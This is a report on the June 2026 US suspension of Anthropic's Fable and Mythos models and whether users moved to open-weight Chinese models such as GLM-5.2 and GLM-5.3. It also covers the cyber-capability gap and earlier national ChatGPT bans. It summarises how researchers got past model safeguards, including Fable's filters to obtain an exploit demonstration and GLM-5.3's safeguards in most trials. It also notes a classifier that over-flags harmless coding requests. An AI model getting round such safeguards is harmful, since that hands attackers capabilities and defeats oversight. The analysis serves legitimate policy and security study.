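On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable went to the general public with the strongest filters Anthropic had put on any model. Mythos had fewer filters and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

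Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

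Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, saying that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If so, an attacker who wanted this capability could have got it from another model that night. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had gone out without an interagency review and hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

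On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and had to buy credits after that. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these terms the government demanded.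 The usage limits look like an ordinary commercial decision, and Anthropic had required 30-day retention of Fable users' data from the start.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that described a much less restrictive arrangement. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with the government.

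The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The Commerce Department instead required a licence under a separate power, export-control law. The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, but the letter of 12 June cut off their access to one of those models.

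Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first, but OpenAI wrote more softly of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The public got the model on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

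A 13-day delay to an unreleased product is a weak test of substitution, because nobody lost a tool they were already using. Anyone who wanted GPT-5.6 could keep using GPT-5.5 and wait.

### Before and after, with nobody to compare

Researchers would call the Fable withdrawal a natural experiment, because something outside the users' control suddenly changed their access. No one left Fable that Friday for a cheaper tool, so the withdrawal avoids one of the main problems with the usage trends discussed at the start of this report.

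A good natural experiment needs a group that the event didn't affect, but everyone lost access to Fable at the same time. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans would have kept access while foreigners lost it, and the difference between the two groups would have been a decent estimate of the gate's effect. Instead, researchers can only compare the days in June when Fable was available with the days when it wasn't.

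Fable had also been out for only three days. It quickly reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 on one large platform, but few companies can have rebuilt anything around it in that time. The research firm Forrester judged the direct loss to Anthropic limited for this reason. People who lose a tool after three days probably go back to what they used before.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post, gives the most detailed account of where the traffic went. It groups models on OpenRouter by vendor and calculates each vendor's weekly share of prompt tokens, the text that users send to models. It concludes that Anthropic lost share to Z.ai's GLM models. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face later used, came out on 16 June.

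| Vendor | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change, first to last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −6.8 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −3.2 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.1 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +2.8 |
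| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −0.7 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −3.0 |

The post's headline figure is that Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points from the week of 9–15 June, when curiosity about the newly launched Fable had pushed it up. Measured from the week before, the loss is 1.5 points. The earlier week is the better baseline for judging whether the order left Anthropic worse off than if it had never released Fable, while the launch week is closer to what Anthropic might have had if Fable had stayed. Neither baseline is ideal, because interest in a new model often fades after launch and the launch week already includes three days without Fable.

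Anthropic's traffic stayed above its pre-launch level. Between the first and last weeks of the analysis, it rose by more than a fifth, from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, as total volume grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion. Its traffic in the last week was about 5% lower than in launch week.

Google lost twice as many percentage points of market share as Anthropic did, and DeepSeek lost more than four times as many, though no order applied to either company. The combined share of the five Chinese vendors in the table fell from 66.8% to 65.8%, so GLM's gain could have come largely from DeepSeek and Tencent. Market shares can't confirm this because they record each vendor's total, not which vendors users switched between.

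The daily figures are a sharper test of whether the order alone pushed people towards GLM. Anthropic switched Fable off on a Friday evening, and GLM-5.2 appeared the following Tuesday. If the order had been enough, traffic to GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, should have risen in between. It fell from a usual 63 billion tokens a day to 42 billion on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, then jumped to 231 billion on the day Z.ai announced the new model. GLM-5.1 may not have been good enough to replace Fable, and two of the three days were a weekend, but the rise still coincided with the new model's release rather than Fable's withdrawal.

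The post says GLM-5.2 came out one day after the ban, but the gap was four days, and it dates Fable's return to 3 July instead of 1 July. It also gives GLM a starting share of zero, which is wrong by its own daily numbers. GLM-5.1 had about 1.8% of the traffic in the first week, at 63 billion tokens a day, and the weekly table seems to leave it out. Including it makes GLM's rise about 5.4 points.

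The eight vendors' shares also add up to 99.8% in the first week, which leaves almost nothing for Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) or Alibaba, even though Fortune (2026) reported that both had models in OpenRouter's top five in July. The analysis therefore probably covers only the most popular models, and its shares are best read as rough indications.

### The long rise of Chinese models

One part of the table matches other reporting. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had a combined share of 33% in the week of 2–8 June, and Asharq Al-Awsat reported that their share had fallen to that level from 55% in January. If the two sources measured the same thing, the entire fall came before the order, at a rate of about one percentage point a week. The companies lost another 3.6 points over the next three weeks, which is only slightly faster.

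Chinese models began gaining share on OpenRouter long before the withdrawal. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) put Chinese labs at 52% of traffic among the nine largest vendors in mid-April 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* found that open-weight labs' share rose from 40% in March to 60% by mid-June.

American companies also turned to Chinese models. Park, a writer for Forkast, cites CNBC figures showing that these models accounted for 4.5% of the companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025 and at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) put the share at about 60% by July, and at 63% in the first week of that month.

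The gap between the 46% and 63% figures more likely comes from different ways of counting than from the ban. CNBC published its peak of 46% on 7 July, so the two figures overlap in time. Fable was also back on sale that week.

Price is the usual explanation for the long rise. Park puts the saving from Chinese open models at 60% to 90%. A user named Meinhold told Fortune (2026) that they were "pretty close on code and research" and, at their price, good enough. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) shows that by mid-September its most-used model was American again. It was GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Some of the demand for cheap Chinese models may have been for cheap models, whoever made them.

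New releases can also shift traffic quickly without government action. The software company Vercel publishes monthly figures for AI Gateway, its service similar to OpenRouter. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek went from under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to 17% in May, almost entirely on two new models. In July, when Fable was available again, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and total Kimi traffic more than quadrupled within the month. GLM-5.2's traffic in June looks much like DeepSeek's in May and Kimi's in July.

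### What a routing platform can't see

OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't cover the whole market or usage on a provider's own service. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would have used it through Anthropic's apps or a large cloud company. The rankings include none of that usage, and they also leave out requests that users keep private. They count tokens rather than people, so a few companies running busy coding agents can outweigh thousands of small customers, and if one of those companies changes a single setting, the result can look like a migration of users.

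The figures are even less useful for estimating the diversion share, because they cover only hosted copies, which someone could monitor. Even if every point that Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, the shift would have been from one hosted model to another.

### Vercel's customers and Ramp's businesses

Anthropic's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway was 32% in both May and June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), even though GLM-5.2's daily traffic there grew about fiftyfold in its first two weeks.

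Anthropic's share of spending did fall, from 65% to 61%, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. OpenAI's share of tokens fell at the same time, so customers were sending it a smaller share of their work, but that work was more expensive. Some people who had wanted Fable for difficult jobs may have taken them to OpenAI, another monitored American provider. The evidence for this is weak, because the monthly figures mix the days before and after the order, and Anthropic's share had also been about 61% in April.

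Ramp, a financial-software company, tracks which American businesses pay for AI. Its report *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* says that the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June, to 42.4%. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share using platforms that serve many models, Ramp's rough proxy for open-weight and Chinese models, rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8%. Of those platform users, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, so most had added a supplier without dropping Anthropic.

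These figures rule out a mass departure of customers but not a partial shift, because a company that moved half its work elsewhere would still count as an Anthropic customer. A later press report, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, attributed a June slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth largely to the government's decision and added that growth had since rebounded. The withdrawal therefore seems to have cost Anthropic money, but that loss could have come from customers who waited two weeks for Fable as well as from those who left.

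### What customers said

The loudest protest came from security professionals. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the order. It had over 40 signatures by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and more than a hundred by Tuesday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Signatories included executives and engineers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Google.

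Signatories of the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". They also wrote in the letter that the Mythos-class models weren't uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, that others could reproduce the disputed findings with GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet or Kimi, and that many of them used other commercial and open-source models for security work every day. These claims are compatible, since the best model overall may not be the only one that can do a given task. But the letter suggests that these defenders could keep working without Fable, mostly with monitored models. Because many signatories already used open-weight models, a signatory's use of one in late June wouldn't show that they had switched to it because of the withdrawal.

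Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, came closest to predicting diversion. She told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels", particularly in teams that depend on engineers who aren't US citizens. That worry is sensible for a lasting nationality rule, but it could not come true in that form in June because Anthropic's shutdown applied to citizens and foreigners alike. Neither Gloster nor the signatories described anyone who had moved to such channels.

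There are a few anecdotes from developers. *Quantitative Analysis* mentions some who were satisfied after spending a weekend and $20 building small projects with GLM-5.2, and others who found that it kept repeating itself without making progress. It also quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement".

### Who came back

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) has the best evidence on whether users returned. Fable's daily volume on Vercel's gateway went back almost exactly to its level before the ban, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before.

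The data don't establish that. Suppose 100 teams tried Fable in its first few days and all of them returned in July, along with 900 others who now had a whole month to try it. Nine in ten teams would be new, but none would have left. The steady volume does suggest that some early teams stayed away or used Fable less, since 900 new teams should otherwise have increased it. But early teams may have used it less in July because they had been testing it heavily in launch week. Vercel doesn't report the share of June's teams that returned, which is needed to work out how many left.

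In July, Fable accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway, yet Anthropic's total share rose only from 61% to 65%. Most of Fable's business therefore probably came from customers who would otherwise have bought other Anthropic models. These customers likely fell back on those models during the June withdrawal, when Opus 4.8 was still available.

Fable was not especially popular even after its return. It made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic over the following month, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which attributes the low share to Fable's price, about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The stricter classifier probably also discouraged use. Anthropic's overall reach kept growing, to 43.8% of American businesses in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

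A developer on a routing platform has much less reason to stick with a substitute than a family that has learned to run a home-built insulin loop. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. In July, three-quarters of its larger customers moved at least a tenth of their work from one model to another, even though no government ordered a model off the market that month.

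## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: what the ungated alternative offers

Switching models is easy only if another model can do the work. In the summer of 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released two open-weight models that were good enough at security work for many people to consider leaving a gated model.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June 2026, the day after the US order against Anthropic, and published the weights three days later. The model has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially.

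Few people own a computer that could run GLM-5.2. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a compressed version on cloud servers with data-centre processors. Even that version needs about 750 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. DeepSeek v3, a slightly smaller model, needed about $256,000 of hardware in early 2025.

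Paying someone else to run the model is far cheaper than running it yourself. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of Fable 5's price, and sells coding subscriptions from $12.60 a month, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, where it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model from February. AISI also tested it on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A long run cost about $46, compared with $85 for either Opus model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The ranges had no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might still fail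 against a well-protected company.

CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as about equal to that of Opus 4.6 and below that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Early press coverage was more favorable. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which cited evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, said GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent rivaled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost.

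Testers got different results on how often GLM-5.2 refuses. It refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but never refused during ten tasks that involved developing an exploit. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference, since GLM-5.2 seems to refuse because of a stated bad motive and not because of the technical work itself. That suits defenders whom Fable has refused and attackers who don't state their motive equally well.

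### What Z.ai held back, and for how long

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners would get access during the delay, in controlled environments. KrASIA, a business publication, describes a narrower restriction that applied only to the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, which verified users could also access. It is therefore unclear how much of the model ordinary customers could use in those two weeks.

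*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with its partners, and contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone can now download the full model. Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, shows 410,074 downloads in a month and links to 37 compressed versions. One person can download a model many times, so the download figure is not a count of users. Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it could not control how people would change or use the model.

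The one remaining condition is that a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before selling others access to the model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The rule covers the largest cloud companies, which probably have the most staff to investigate misuse, but not smaller hosts or private users.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai got all of the improvement from further training. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are further apart on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a flaw into a working attack. CAISI and Z.ai both ran this test, on different models:

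| Model | CAISI's result | Z.ai's result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | |
| GLM-5.3 | | 54.4 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 76.5 |
| Fable 5 | | 78.0 |

The two testers' results differ by only two or three points on both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, so a rough comparison between the columns seems fair. On that comparison, GLM-5.3 scores close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic in April considered too dangerous for general release.

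### What has happened since the release

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but regardless of its figures, anyone who has GLM-5.3's weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

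In October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real attack. When a software maker publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on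 preparation and experiments. They spent a similar sum trying to do the same with Google's Chrome, without success.

By then the security industry was already under strain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software. Defenders with Mythos could have found many of these flaws, and a disclosed flaw is often one that somebody is about to fix, so the disclosures alone don't show that GLM-5.3 was to blame.

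### Who can see misuse of an open-weight model

The researchers at Epoch AI bought access to GLM-5.3 from companies that host it, so those companies could in principle have watched the attacks take shape. How much anyone can see depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
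| A third-party host | The host, but not the developer | The host |
| A company's own servers | The company, if it keeps logs | The company, for its own staff |
| A private machine | Only the user | Nobody |

A user who moves from Fable to Z.ai's own service still has a provider that can monitor them, but that provider may not act on misuse. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards or refusals from any provider they used, including Z.ai. They had described the task as a security exercise, but said that their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. The providers may have accepted the explanation or may not have been monitoring. This is one experiment on one model, but it suggests that providers don't effectively monitor some hosted use.

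When a company runs the model on servers it controls, internal logs can expose an employee who misuses it, and investigators can ask for the logs after an incident. Hugging Face's July investigation is an example of this setup. The logs offer no protection if the company itself is the attacker. Many of these companies rent their servers, so the cloud provider knows who is paying and for how much computing power, but it normally doesn't read the customer's prompts.

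Nobody else can see requests on a private machine, so the first sign of misuse may be the damage to a victim. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers to manage teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them, and notes that Anthropic has documented similar operations by its own users. Anthropic could see those operations because it hosted the model, but no AI company could write such a report about a private copy of GLM-5.3.

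Hardware limits how many people can reach this last level. In August 2025, Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year. Someone who runs models only at home may therefore be up to a year behind.

### How many months behind

Estimates from the second half of 2026 of the gap between open-weight and closed models range from three to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch AI's cybersecurity score, which combines results from several tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By then, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1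 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November. AISI tested Kimi on new ranges in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
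| Epoch AI, October, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| AISI, December, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | about 5 months |

The estimates differ partly because the groups measured the gap to different dates. AISI's July figures run from one model's release to the other's. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about seven weeks. A gap counted this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Measured at GLM-5.3's release, Epoch AI's gap would be roughly five months, well within AISI's range. Raschka gives both figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December.

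The groups also measured different abilities, and a model can be closer to the frontier in ordinary coding than in long attacks. Raschka compared Kimi only with models the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The comparison therefore leaves out the models behind the strictest gates, which is a drawback for a question about gates. This doesn't make the three-month figure wrong for ordinary customers, who couldn't have used those models.

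Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, deliberately or not. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test that CAISI had written itself.

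For cybersecurity, about five months at release seems the most reasonable single figure for late 2026. Private tests might well give a longer one.

### What the gate still withholds

As long as the closed models keep improving and hold a five-month lead, a gate always withholds the newest few months of progress, but it can't withhold any particular ability for long. The US government restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, and less than five months later anyone could download a model that performed about as well on three of AISI's ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so they may still differ on the most difficult attacks.

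A narrower gap weakens a gate in two ways. More of the people it turns away will find the alternative good enough, which raises the diversion share *d* in the break-even rule, and those who mean harm can do more with it, which raises the unmonitored harm *u*. In an invented case where monitored access would cause one unit of harm per person, a gate with *d* at 20% and *u* at 2 cuts expected harm by 60%. If a better open-weight model doubles both numbers, the same gate raises expected harm by 60%.

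The gap in months can also be a poor guide to who will switch. CAISI turned off the closed models' external filters to measure their full capability, but unvetted customers never get that version. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol almost always declines requests for advanced security help, so GLM-5.3 may be the better tool today for someone who needs that help and can't pass the vetting, even if it is months behind on benchmarks.

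### Using the lead to repair software

The best argument for gates is that defenders can make good use of a gap of a few months, which AISI calls "preparation time." Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software by the time comparable models arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai's two-week delay was much too short for work on that scale, although the company offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

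Finding a flaw, however, protects nobody until users install the fix, and the Firefox experiment suggests that a published fix can help attackers before then. Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build each attack. Ament and colleagues want developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Otherwise, some of the flaws that defenders find during the lead will be easier to exploit once the lead runs out.

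The lead also goes only to users who pass the gate. A small security team that can't get into the top tiers gets the new abilities when the open-weight model is released, the same day attackers do. It has no time to prepare and benefits from the lead only through fixes that other people make.

A commentary in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their systems. The advice is sensible, but securing systems takes time, and access gates are one of the few ways to gain that time.

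Lambert doubts that the time was worth much. A few weeks before Black October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April, since little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert still largely thinks so, though more nervously. But by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos to look for flaws. If that work helped keep the first month calm, we can't infer from that month what would have happened in April without the work.

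## Bans by countries and employers, and age checks on websites

The US order of June 2026 cut off every Fable user at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Some earlier restrictions applied in one country or state but not in its neighbours, which let researchers estimate what would have happened without the restrictions. In these cases, too, many people who run into a ban keep using the banned tool and hide it, which is easy to mistake for switching to another tool.

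People in blocked countries who still reach ChatGPT haven't switched to another tool. OpenAI can still read their requests, though it may not know who or where they are, so this hidden use doesn't add to the diversion share.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI was collecting and processing personal data illegally. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from the next day until 28 April, when OpenAI met the authority's demands, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024).

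Before the ban ended, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered, probably because developers had spent the time looking for ways round the ban.

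That figure covered only published software releases, which the developers made on about 2.4% of days, and it held only for people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison group. They measure how activity changed in Italy between the four working days before the ban and the four after it, then subtract the change in the comparison countries. Overall, they find no significant effect on the amount or quality of output. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and the effect then shrank. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes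 had been slowing these users down, or that it had distracted them.

Both versions also use Google data to test whether Italians looked for ways round the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban began, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52.2 points relative to an estimate based on other EU countries. The scale sets the busiest day of the period at 100. The increase faded over the next three days.

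These figures can't show what share of Italy's ChatGPT users got round the ban, because a search isn't the same as use and the scale doesn't count people. Searches may have faded because people had found what they needed or because they had given up.

A longer study suggests that quite a few people went without ChatGPT. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal before, during and after Italy's four-week ban. Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. If nearly everyone who relied on ChatGPT had quickly regained access, output should have barely changed. The average includes developers who had never used ChatGPT, so the loss among its users was presumably larger.

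But the two studies' results conflict. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by about 15% among the newest quarter of users, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT. The difference in the studies' length can't fully explain this, because Bonabi's team estimated a 7.9% fall in the first week alone. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone was active on a given day, while Bonabi's team counted how much they did. The studies also used different comparison countries. Neither study is a sound basis for estimating how many Italians went without ChatGPT.

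Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available. If they had, output should have fallen less in programming languages that Copilot supported. It fell by 5.2% in those languages and by 8.5% in the others. The researchers treat these results as similar and find no evidence of substantial switching. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is in the direction switching would produce, so a modest shift remains possible.

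Their check on hidden use is weaker. They got similar results when they looked only at the first week, assuming that few people would have started using a VPN by then. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that VPN searches peaked on the first working day, which casts doubt on this assumption.

The studies also disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues write that no other general chatbot was available. Their account is more convincing because they give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. They also date the public release of Meta's Llama models to July 2023. Italians who lost ChatGPT in April 2023 therefore had few alternatives, and the diversion share was probably tiny. But a similar ban in 2026 would affect people who could download models far better than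 the ChatGPT of 2023.

Bolici and colleagues concluded from 15,005 posts on X that such bans are probably ineffective and unpopular. Most of the posts were critical, and some users helped each other get around the ban. But they kept only posts that mentioned ChatGPT and at least one of ten keywords, including "VPN" and the Italian for "alternative", so they were bound to find many posts about workarounds.

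### Scientists in countries without legal access

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) examined the abstracts of preprints (papers posted before journal publication) to estimate how often scientists in those countries used it anyway.

They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the polished versions. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", and a classifier can learn habits like these. They then ran the classifier on preprints posted up to March 2024.

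The share of preprints flagged by the classifier did not differ significantly between countries with and without legal access in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it was the only major chatbot. By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. This gap appeared before Baidu released Ernie Bot, the first major legal alternative in China, to the general public at the end of that month, so much of the chatbot use in China was probably of ChatGPT or another foreign model that was also off limits.

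The classifier's mistakes can't explain a gap of 11 percentage points. It wrongly flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and this error rate was no higher overall in countries without access.

A more serious problem is that the classifier detects only the use of ChatGPT on the text of the abstract. Chinese scientists often have more reason to get their English polished than British or American ones, who may use ChatGPT to write code or summarise papers and leave no trace in the abstract. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this. An editing company could also have used ChatGPT to polish the text, in which case the scientist may never have used it.

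Even if the estimates are accurate, use in China might have been higher still without the block. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, assuming that demand would be similar. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries without access. They conclude that the restriction "has proven ineffective in science".

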